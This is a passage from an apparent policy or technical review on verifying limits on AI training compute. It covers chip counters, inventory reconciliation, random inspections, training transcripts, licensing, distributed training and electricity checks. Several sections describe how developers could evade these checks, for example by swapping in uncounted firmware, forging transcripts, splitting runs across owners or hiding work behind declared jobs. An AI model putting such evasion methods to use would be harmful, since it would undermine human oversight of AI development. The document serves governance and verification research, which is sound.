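Controlling which chips can communicate is a better way to link their reports than adding a run number to each one, which wouldn't work if the owner's software supplies the number. In one version of Petrie and Aarne's protocol for encrypted clusters, a chip can send readable data to others only after an outside body approves the connections and supplies the keys. The approvals then show which chips could have worked together, but not whether two jobs that ran one after the other on those chips belonged to the same model.

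To combine counts from many chips, the count has to travel with the data. Petrie and colleagues call the record that carries it a "receipt", which an auditor could trace back to the random numbers training started from. In Petrie and Aarne's more detailed version, every chip restarts before a run to clear its memory, and the interlock on its data path gives it a new session ID and a count of zero. When a chip sends results to another, its interlock attaches a list of all the chips whose work could have influenced those results, with a count for each. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own list and keeps the higher count for any chip on both lists.

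Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With one running total per chip, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's list contains 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000.

Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list for 100,000 chips takes 2.8 megabytes and one for a million chips takes 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small next to the gigabytes that chips exchange. If a chip made 100 transfers a second and sent the longer list with each, the lists would use 2.8 gigabytes a second, almost 3% of what a modern network card can carry. That is tolerable, but they suggest letting intermediate machines summarize groups of chips where necessary.

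The list can overcount the work behind a model because it covers everything that could have influenced the model. If a chip spent a month serving customers and then joined a training run without restarting, that month's work would count toward the model.

Totals for different models can also overlap legitimately. If a developer trains a base model with $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and then makes two variants with $10^{24}$ FLOP each, each variant took $8.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to create. Adding those two figures gives $16.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about twice the $8.2 \times 10^{25}$ that the chips performed. An auditor needs the detailed lists, not just the totals, to remove the overlap.

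The traced total leaves out work whose results a chip never sends anywhere, because those results don't appear on any other chip's list. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts at generating artificial reasoning examples. The legal total can include such discarded samples, so it could be higher than the traced total.

Someone could also train on unmetered chips and bring in the result disguised as a dataset. Petrie and Aarne would have the interlock record the hash and size of incoming data, and have an auditor later confirm that the data came from people. Small amounts of data could come in without explanation, as long as the log recorded the running total.

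### Chips that send no report

A chip sends no reports if it is broken, in storage or hidden in an undeclared building, and an idle chip may send none if its owner has switched it off. These cases look the same from a distance, so even the total for one owner depends on an inventory of that owner's chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that developers could report selectively if nobody knows which devices make up a cluster.

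Shavit proposes a directory that records the owner of every data-center AI chip. Tracking would begin at the chip factories, because fewer than two dozen could make suitable chips in 2023, and owners would have to report resales and damage. Existing records are less complete. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the US export-control agency's shipment records show what a buyer has received over time but not what the buyer has now. Only data centers with "validated end user" status must keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

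An inspector can tell most of the silent chips apart by asking to see them:

| State of the chip | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|
| Idle or stored | It starts, answers a fresh challenge, and its total has barely risen since the last report |
| Broken | The chip is there but doesn't answer |
| Secretly used on site | It answers, but its total has risen |
| Hidden or sold | The owner can't produce it |

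A visual check alone isn't enough. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the alleged scheme included setting up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to see. They recommend checking that equipment works, and consider a signed response from a running chip stronger evidence than a serial number. They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which would leave little time to bring a chip back from another country.

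Some chips will stop reporting simply because they fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. If the owner could report chips as dead without handing them over, a few hundred of those reported dead could be working chips.

An owner could also hide work on a chip that never leaves the building by loading firmware that doesn't count operations, running the chip for a week, then restoring the approved version. The next report would show an unchanged total, as if the chip had been off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a separate hardware counter that rises with every cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. A nonzero reading would reveal that the chip had run this way, but not what it had done.

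### Unaccounted chips and unaccounted work

Nuclear inspectors have to reconcile inventories too. They compare a plant's books with what they measure there and call the difference "material unaccounted for":

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening inventory} + \text{additions} - \text{removals}) - \text{closing inventory}.$$

The same sum works for chips. If an owner started with 100,000, bought 5,000, sold 2,000 and handed in 450 broken ones, he should have 102,550. If inspectors find 102,500, then 50 are unaccounted for.

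Plutonium in solution or powder is harder to account for than chips because it has to be measured, and every measurement has some error. If a plant processed 8,000 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kilograms even if nothing had been stolen. That is ten times the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses as the approximate amount from which someone might make a bomb. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so the number unaccounted for should be zero, and each missing chip needs an explanation.

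*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a data center that records what its chips did, lets a verifier check the records, and then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a forbidden training run. Over a year, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilization, takes 6.9 million chip-hours, or 0.8% of the total. The owner would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours to rule out such a run. For a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, accounting for a little over 92% would be enough.

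That first target looks very difficult to meet if the verifier has to estimate how much chip time each declared job needed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a utilization range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the hardware. Secure operation counters would remove much of this uncertainty, but the owner would still have to explain what the operations were for. Computation also leaves no stockpile for an inspector to remeasure, so a counter error is harder to correct later than an error in a plutonium inventory.

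### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can't open every chip, but they can choose some at random and compare their counters with the logged reports. If a fraction $f$ of the chips is falsified, the chance that $n$ inspections find at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n.$$

Each inspection misses the falsified chips with probability $1-f$, and all $n$ must miss for the falsification to go undetected. With $f = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, the probability of detection $P$ is 95%. The table gives the samples needed for a fleet of 100,000 and how long the falsified chips would take to reach the EU's threshold at 40% utilization.

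| Falsified chips | Inspections for a 95% chance | Time to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 29 | 29 days |
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 | 9.5 months |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,995 | 7.9 years |

Several hundred inspections therefore seem enough for this fleet if the concern is a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. This depends on the size of the fleet, because one percent of ten million chips is 100,000, which could finish the same run in about three days.

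The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Inspectors choose from every chip the owner has. A hidden chip that isn't in the inventory has no chance of selection.
- The owner can't predict the choice or repair a falsified chip before the inspector arrives.
- An inspection always recognizes a falsified chip. If it succeeds only half the time, 300 inspections have a 78% chance of finding one, not 95%.
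- Inspectors choose chips individually. Checking five whole racks of 72 chips gives a sample of 360, but if the owner has put all his falsified chips in 1% of the racks, the chance of finding any is only 5%.

The formula also assumes the fleet is much larger than the sample, so it underestimates the chance of finding a falsified chip in a small fleet. If ten chips in a fleet of 1,000 were falsified, inspecting 300 would find at least one of them about 97% of the time.

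A clean sample doesn't prove that every chip's report is accurate. If 100 chips in a fleet of 100,000 had falsified reports, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 74% of the time.

### Shavit's snapshots

In 2023, Shavit proposed using random inspection to check what a chip is computing. The firmware would pause the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in his example, and copy the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. The chip would keep only a hash of the copy. The timing is random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

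The developer also keeps a "training transcript" containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for tampering, and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer must provide weights that match it and a transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors check the transcript by repeating parts of the training on computers that both sides trust, so the developer's data stays confidential.

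A sampled chip provides evidence only if it took part in the run and saved a snapshot during it. Suppose a run uses $K$ of an owner's $C$ chips for $T$ days, and each chip saves $r$ snapshots a day on average. The chance that one sampled chip has evidence is

$$q = \frac{K}{C}\left(1 - e^{-rT}\right),$$

and $q$ takes the place of $f$ in the sampling formula. At full speed, $10^{25}$ FLOP in 30 days takes about 3,860 chips of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. In a fleet of 100,000 with one snapshot every ten days, $q$ is 3.7%, and a 90% chance of detection takes 62 inspections a month. Shavit's own table gives 771 a year for a run of almost this size. A real run would use more chips because none works at full speed, which makes it easier to catch.

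If the law allows training up to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a snapshot from the permitted part of a run does not prove a violation. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs that reach at least twice the limit, in which the forbidden part is at least as long as the permitted part. A regulator could compensate by setting the detection threshold at half the legal limit.

For ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that catching a $10^{25}$ FLOP run within 30 days would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. This suggests the inspections are manageable, but the comparison doesn't include checking the transcripts, which is harder.

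A developer who wants to forge a training transcript knows the model's real history and may use a lot of computing power to invent a false one. The developer could, for example, falsely claim that a snapshot shows the random weights from before training. Shavit's remedy is to require starting weights that anyone can regenerate from a short number. He builds on "proof of learning", a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues for proving who trained a model, but notes that later researchers found ways to fool it. He leaves a secure and efficient way to check transcripts as an open problem.

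Shavit's firmware couldn't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. He would exempt some chips until researchers solved that problem, so his guarantee covers only the chips an owner lets inspectors monitor.

### Later work on checking declared training

Choi and colleagues took up the transcript problem later in 2023. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes their proposal to put the training data in a verifiably random order, which defeats forgeries that need a carefully chosen sequence. They also used models' tendency to remember the data they saw most recently. If a saved model doesn't remember the data that supposedly came just before it, the transcript is suspect. They supported these checks with limited experiments. A random order fixed in advance also doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data as it learns.

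Random sampling can easily miss a forgery in which a developer joins the records of two separate runs and presents them as one. If only one of a transcript's 1,000 segments contains the false join, the sampling formula gives a 1% chance of finding it by repeating ten segments at random. Choi and colleagues therefore favor tests that need little computation on every segment over computationally intensive tests on a few.

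Accounting for chip-hours helps here too, because an owner who has explained nearly all of them has little computing power left to make forgeries. But he could fill the account with work that never happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists three ways: declaring the same job twice, submitting code full of useless operations that he never ran, and claiming to have run a model whose answers he could predict with less computation. A verifier could search for near-duplicates, inspect the code, and ask for the intermediate results of the declared work. According to the paper, useless operations are the hardest of these to detect. Physical measurements may provide another check. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) compared the current drawn by one GPU with recordings of its declared work and detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden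 among ordinary use.

A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines several of these methods. Its parties would accept continuous on-site verification of total chip use at declared sites, and inspectors would rerun declared work to check the declarations. Neither step covers undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that this problem is worse for rules on running finished models, which takes relatively few chips. Verifying such rules with high confidence would require monitoring virtually every relevant cluster.

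## Training runs spread across many licensed chips

A license on each chip limits that chip, but a developer can use as many chips as it can get. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert cycles into FLOP, Petrie's example license lasts 6.8 days and covers about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP therefore takes about 425,000 licenses, however the developer divides them among chips:

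| Chips | Licenses per chip | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 425,000 | 1 | One week |
| 42,500 | 10 | Ten weeks |
| 4,250 | 100 | Almost two years |

Every chip in the table stays within its allowance. A lifetime limit on each chip wouldn't help much. To keep 42,500 chips from reaching $10^{26}$ FLOP together, the authorizer would have to switch each one off permanently after ten weeks, and nobody would buy a chip on those terms. A limit on training runs has to apply to a unit larger than a single chip.

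### Chips, time, owners and cloud providers

Using more chips for less time each doesn't help a developer escape random inspection. Shavit proved this for his snapshot scheme. The run takes the same total chip-time however many chips share it, so the chips save the same number of snapshots on average. Spreading those snapshots over more chips makes a random sample of chips more likely to include one that holds a snapshot. The proof covers chips that work at the same time and chips that take turns.

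A developer can also train for longer, but at some point it would do better to wait and start later with better hardware, better software and more money. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest run worth doing,

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I},$$

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At current rates, $T$ is about 4.5 months. Under a treaty that slowed all three, it could be about two years. An authorizer that adds up an owner's work over a fixed period should therefore make the period longer than $T$, or a run could straddle two periods and stay under the limit in both. A treaty that slows progress would need a longer period than today's rules.

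Several chip owners can train one model together. *Covenant-72B*, a language model trained over the internet, had at least 70 participants, who could join or leave freely. The project was run openly, but a regulator who looked at any one participant's chips would have seen only a small job.

A customer who owns no chips can rent them from several cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares this to "structuring" in finance, where a money launderer breaks up a large payment to stay under a reporting threshold. It estimates that a customer would need more than ten providers to get around a compute threshold this way, and predicts that the number will rise as training runs grow. That prediction seems right for frontier runs, but a run just above a fixed threshold needs the same number of providers each year, while more companies become large enough to host a share of it.

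### Why the chips have to communicate

Chips can train one model together only if they exchange results. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes part of a batch of data, calculates how the model's weights should change, and combines its changes with the other groups' before the next batch. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes chips updating one another several times a second.

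Inside a data center, fast links make this possible. Over a home internet connection, it would be hopeless. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the case of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. If each change took 32 bits and a site could upload 60 million bits a second, sending and receiving one set of changes would take

$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32}{60 \times 10^{6}} \approx 716{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

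or more than eight days. The model needed about 235,000 such updates, so training would take some 5,000 years.

In low-communication training, sites exchange results less often and send less data. With DiLoCo (Douillard and colleagues, 2023), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Epoch AI reports that the sites went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. Later methods also compress the changes. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each site send only the largest changes, one in every 64, rounded to two bits. Each site kept the remainder and counted it toward later exchanges. This made each message 146 times smaller. Since the sites exchanged results only once every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400. A license that charged for data sent between sites would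 therefore have left almost all of this run uncharged, but the drop in traffic would not have affected charges based on cycles or operations.

### How large these runs have become

*Covenant-72B* has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 sites took part at a time, 16.9 on average, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Lidin and colleagues measured the time lost to communication with each site limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. They compare it with INTELLECT-1, an internet run from 2024, and with an earlier test of their own method:

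| Run | Parameters | Sites | Computing time per round | Exchange time per round | Share of time computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | About 14 | 38 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 82.1% |
| Earlier test | 8 billion | 15 | 4.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 95.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 20 | 20 minutes | 70 seconds | 94.5% |

(These are shares of time, not of a chip's peak speed.)

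*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit-per-second network. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a 2-billion-parameter model on smaller equipment, 16 separate GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

Waiting is only part of the cost. When sites train separately for a while, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of the work. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost as much again, 10,000 sites would need

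$$1.5^{\log_8 10{,}000} \approx 6$$

times as many operations as a single cluster for an equally good model. Nobody has tested this at such a scale. If it's roughly right, it helps the authorizer, because the chips would use up about six times as many licenses.

*Covenant-72B* doesn't show an obvious loss of quality. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens in an ordinary data center. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2's 84.3%. But the two models used different data, and LLaMA-2 was already old by 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the drift reduced quality.

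The run used about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the equivalent of 2,000 of Petrie's licenses. The EU's threshold is 21 times higher, and $10^{26}$ FLOP is 208 times higher. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models of the day. It found that internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. At those rates, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

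The gap in speed may be larger than Epoch AI thought. It gave the network behind *Covenant-72B* an effective speed of $9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, about 300 times below a frontier data center. But the published settings imply that the average 16.9 sites processed about 199 million tokens in each round of 1,270 seconds. With 72.7 billion parameters, that gives

$$\frac{6 \times 72.7 \times 10^{9} \times 199 \times 10^{6}}{1{,}270} \approx 6.8 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP/s},$$

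which is more than 4,000 times below the data center. At that speed, the network would need almost five years to reach the EU's threshold.

The discussion so far concerns volunteers and small companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats them separately from large technology companies that train one model across several of their own data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt corporate run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Such a run could far exceed any threshold, but an authorizer could easily add up the sites' licenses because the sites would be huge and have one owner.

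Communication eventually limits the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit for an efficient three-month run at about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP with present technology. That is 200 times a regulatory threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, so regulators can't count on the communication limit to enforce their thresholds.

The harder case is a developer who spreads a run out on purpose. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold using only sites too small to require registration, though this would cost more than using one cluster. The simulations extrapolate a long way, since their main efficiency estimates come from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters, using at most 16 copies of the model. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures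 above $10^{26}$ FLOP very uncertain.

### Pooling allowances by owner

The simplest remedy is for the authorizer to add up the licenses it has signed for one owner and stop signing when the total reaches a budget. This requires nothing new on the chip.

Small owners would hardly be affected. But a chip doing $10^{15}$ FLOP/s at 40% utilization performs about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP a year, so a company with 800 of them reaches $10^{25}$ in a year even if it only serves customers, and one with 8,000 reaches $10^{26}$. Cloud companies and many ordinary businesses would need exceptions. The authorizer couldn't grant these sensibly without knowing what the chips were doing, and it can't learn that from an operation count.

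The pool also depends on an accurate list of owners. If each company's budget is $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten companies secretly working together can reach $10^{26}$. For rented chips, it makes more sense to count operations against the customer's budget, because counting them against the cloud company's would penalize it for its customers' work. The authorizer then needs reliable records of who rented what.

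### Licensing a declared run

The authorizer could instead give each training run its own budget. A developer would declare the size of the run and the starting weights, and the authorizer would sign licenses for that run until they added up to the declared total. To keep undeclared chips out, it could also use the encrypted connections that Petrie and Aarne propose, where an outside body supplies the keys.

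This would burden developers, who would have to declare work before starting it. Researchers run many small experiments and often change their plans, so a sensible rule would exempt runs below some size. The chips used in a large run also change while it is under way. Rahman cites 419 hardware failures in 54 days when Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Each replacement chip would need a license for the same run. Software could issue these licenses automatically, as long as the failed chip's license stopped working.

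A developer could also declare one large run as ten small ones, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. To catch this, the authorizer would have to compare the starting weights of every new run with the final weights of earlier runs, including other companies' runs, and count the earlier work toward the new total.

### Fixed sets and connection caps

Another approach limits which chips can work together. Kulp and colleagues proposed this "fixed set" in their RAND report. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorizes each one to exchange data at high speed only with others in the pod. Connections to chips outside the pod are slow, so combining pods into a large cluster is difficult. The chips check for unauthorized changes and disable themselves if they find any.

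A pod of fewer than about 800 chips couldn't reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in a year by itself. Many ordinary users would never need more than that, but they would have trouble replacing broken chips because a new chip wouldn't belong to the pod. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question.

The more serious problem is how slow the outside connection has to be. Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo were designed to work without high-speed links, so a rule that restricts only those links probably would not stop them, although Rahman writes that fixed sets would directly block the communication DiLoCo needs. The *Covenant-72B* sites managed with upload speeds of 110 megabits a second. At that speed, copying a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters out of a pod takes four hours. A limit a hundred times lower might hinder distributed training, but the same copy would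 then take 17 days, which few legitimate developers would accept.

A more flexible option is an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can connect to. Only a trusted party, such as a regulator, can raise the cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with. To enforce the cap, O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips and controlling the keys. The H100 already has circuits for encrypting PCIe traffic, but the NVLink ports would probably need them too. The encryption would also protect users' models from theft.

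Limiting each chip's connections doesn't limit the size of the cluster. In a ring of ten thousand chips, each chip has only two neighbors, but results can still reach all of them. Limiting cluster size requires information about the whole network, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that processors and network cards can detect only their own surroundings. Management software covers more of the network, but the owner controls it, and data centers use equipment from many suppliers.

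Tampering also takes less work here than under licensing. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry results between clusters that are supposed to be separate. To run 10,000 chips without licenses, an owner would have to defeat the mechanism on every one, but joining two pods might require defeating it on only a few.

### Identifying customers across providers

For rented chips, regulators could require cloud companies to check who their large customers are, as banks do. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours, which they already record for billing, and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. They would not look at the customer's code or data. Most customers would never come near a warning level, but large ones would have to disclose who owns them and what the work is for.

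The totals have to cover all providers, or a customer can split usage among them and stay below the warning level at each. This requires a shared register, which would hold sensitive commercial information. It also requires cooperation between countries, since Ansari notes that a customer refused in one jurisdiction can go to another.

Chip-hours also don't show whether several rented clusters were training one model or doing unrelated work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites Seferis and Fist's argument that providers could detect a split run, but notes that this works only if each provider can recognize training on its own machines. Customer checks don't apply to a developer that owns its chips.

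### What a threshold on one run leaves out

Even if the authorizer could trace every operation to the right run, the total might be a poor guide to what the model can do. Ansari lists distillation and fine-tuning among the ways to get around thresholds, and says no jurisdiction can independently rule them out. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The chips that train the small model don't count the work that went into the larger one, although the small model benefits from it.

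Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, can change how a model behaves at very little cost. Lidin and colleagues turned *Covenant-72B* into a chat assistant with 14.8 billion more tokens. That took

$$6 \times 72.7 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{9} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP},$$

about 1.3% of the original run, or 27 of Petrie's licenses. Anyone who downloads a finished model can do something similar without using a single license for the original training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a separate limit for fine-tuning, $10^{23}$ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. *Covenant-72B*'s fine-tuning would fit under that limit 15 times.

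Developers can also use less compute in training and more on each answer, which Rahman explains can often give the same quality. A model trained below the threshold could then perform like one trained above it, for users who paid for the extra compute.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, makes it less clear what counts as training. It is also easy to spread across sites, because each site can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI reports that generating attempts took four times as much compute as training in INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run of this kind. A threshold that excluded generation would omit 80% of that run's compute.

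A license that counts everything a chip does avoids these omissions, because it charges for fine-tuning, generation and answering users at the same rate.

### Does splitting defeat metering?

O'Gara and colleagues expect better decentralized training to weaken limits on clusters and statements about what chips were doing, but to have less effect on licensing. This seems right, because a chip in Petrie's scheme stops without an up-to-date license, wherever it is and whatever it's connected to. A group with 1,000 licensed chips that can each do $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would need more than three years at full speed to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, and dividing the work among shell companies or small sites wouldn't shorten that time.

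The limit is useful only if the authorizer is willing to refuse licenses. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. If the authorizer approved every request, one week of licenses for that stock would be enough for about 38 runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Splitting a run across many chips therefore defeats a scheme that licenses chips freely and tries to catch large runs afterwards, but it is much less effective against one that restricts how many licensed chips each group can have.

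Restricting licensed chips works only if nearly all useful chips need licenses. The 42,500 chips that could finish the ten-week run are less than 0.3% of the world's stock. If the run had to use thousands of small sites and became six times less efficient, it would still need only about 1.6% of the stock. Rahman notes that an update can't add licensing or fixed sets to many chips already in use, and that a distributed run can combine old chips with new ones.

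He therefore recommends measures that also reach chips without licenses. He rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states, with a low burden on everyone else. The chips would have to support the location checks. Rewards for whistleblowers would work immediately, and he considers them highly effective against private groups but weak against states. A run spread over hundreds of sites needs many people to install and maintain the machines, and any of them could report it. He advises against limiting internet speeds because the burden on the public would be extreme. These ratings are his judgments, and nobody has tested the measures against a real hidden run.

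## Checking counts against electricity and other physical signals

A chip draws electricity whenever it does arithmetic, so an inspector can check usage reports against readings from an electricity meter that the chips' owner doesn't control. The inspector calculates how much energy the reported operations should have needed and compares that with the measured amount. If a tampered counter missed half of a chip's work, the chip would still draw power for all of it. Unlike a second counter on the same chip, the meter can sit in a locked box that only the inspector opens.

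### The energy formula

For a site with $N$ chips over $T$ seconds, the expected energy is

$$E = k\,(N P_0 T + r\,C).$$

Here $P_0$ is the power a chip draws when idle, $C$ is the number of operations, and $r$ is the extra energy each operation uses. The factor $k$ is the site's total consumption divided by the chips' consumption, which accounts for cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment. It equals 1 if the inspector measures at the chips.

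Take a chip that draws 700 W while doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s. Including its idle power, each operation costs on average

$$\frac{700}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 1.75 \times 10^{-12} \text{ joules},$$

or 1.75 picojoules (pJ). A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP then takes about 49 gigawatt-hours (GWh) at the chips. If the counters missed 5% of the work, about 2.4 GWh would be unexplained. A meter accurate to 0.5% would be off by only 0.24 GWh, so it could easily measure the gap.

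The other terms in the formula are harder to determine. Suppose $k$ is 1.2, which makes the site's total 58 GWh. An inspector who knew $k$ only to within 0.05 would have an uncertainty of 2.4 GWh in that total. Idle power adds to the uncertainty. If 80 of the 700 watts are idle power, $r$ is 1.55 pJ. If the chip then runs at half the speed because it keeps waiting for data, the average energy per operation rises from 1.75 to 1.95 pJ, an 11% increase with an innocent explanation.

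The inspector also needs the count of operations the hardware performed, since a legal compute figure may leave out recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared as $10^{25}$ FLOP in which the chips performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. An energy check based on the declared figure would make an honest developer appear to be cheating.

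Measuring closer to the chips removes some uncertainty but takes more equipment. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data center, while precise readings for each chip may require redesigning servers to fit a sensor between every chip and its power supply. A site meter misses electricity from hidden cables or unmetered backup generators, so someone has to look for those in person. A meter for each rack would be a reasonable compromise, because it excludes the building's cooling plant and doesn't require changes to the servers.

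### How much the energy per operation varies

The inspector's biggest problem is that $r$ depends on what the chip is doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on one A100 running matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory arrangement. It was lowest for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros, at 0.786 pJ per operation, and highest for 32-bit arithmetic on values chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible, at 19.5 pJ, or 25 times as much.

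Number format accounted for most of this, a factor of 13.5. The data accounted for a factor of 1.88, and whether the numbers were already in the chip's cache accounted for only 1.04. They expect the cache factor to be larger in jobs that spend more time moving data. Energy also rises with the square of the supply voltage, which changes with the clock speed. They couldn't control the clock on the cluster they used, so they assumed a factor of 1.5 for this effect.

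Other experiments confirm that power use depends on the data being processed. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same 64-bit matrix multiplication on an A100 with different values and saw power vary by up to 67%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that the multiplication drew 67% more power with random values than with fixed ones and ran about 4% slower, so each operation took about 74% more energy. It also cites later tests by Gregersen and colleagues, in which changing the data altered a GPU's power by almost 40%.

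These measurements give the smallest discrepancy that energy alone could prove. An inspector has to allow for the most expensive honest explanation, $r_{\text{high}}$, while a dishonest owner can choose the cheapest way of working, $r_{\text{low}}$. Ignoring errors in the other terms, the share of the work he could leave out of his report is

$$1 - \frac{r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{high}}}.$$

| What the inspector knows | $r_{\text{high}} / r_{\text{low}}$ on the A100 | Share the owner could leave out |
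|---|---|---|
| Total energy only | 24.8 | 96% |
| The work was in 16-bit format | 2.0 | 50% |
| Format and data, but not voltage | 1.56 (partly assumed) | 36% |
| Format, data and voltage | 1.04 | 4% |

The 5% shortfall in the earlier example would therefore be detectable only in the last case. The table somewhat understates what could be detected in the second case, because multiplying zeros doesn't train a model and an owner using real training data couldn't reach either extreme. Even so, a discrepancy of 5% or 10% in 16-bit work proves nothing without more information.

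Predicting each job's power from its size doesn't solve this. *Understanding GEMM Performance and Energy on NVIDIA Ada Lovelace* (2024) reports a model that predicted the power of matrix multiplications with a median error of 5.42% but a mean error of 22.16%, so some predictions were badly wrong. *CompPow* (2026) reports a "good (yet loose)" correlation between how busy the parts of a GPU were and how much power they drew. A better method is to rerun a sample of the declared work on the same type of chip, at the same clock speed, and measure $r$ directly.

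### How much work could hide behind declared work

An owner might report some jobs accurately and run others in secret. The hidden jobs need spare chip time and energy that the inspector would accept as part of the declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated limits on both, assuming that inspectors had already confirmed that the declared jobs ran.

In their worst case, the declared work is in 16-bit format and uses 42% of the A100's capacity. That leaves 58% of the time for hidden work, which can run twice as fast in 8-bit. The hidden operations could then equal

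$$0.58 \times 2 = 1.16$$

times everything the chip could do in 16-bit over the whole period, and the uncertainty about energy is large enough to cover them. This is a deliberately cautious bound, which assumes that the owner can get the best of every measured range at once. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule with matching energy that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With strong extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage, the inspector could lower the bound to 0.059.

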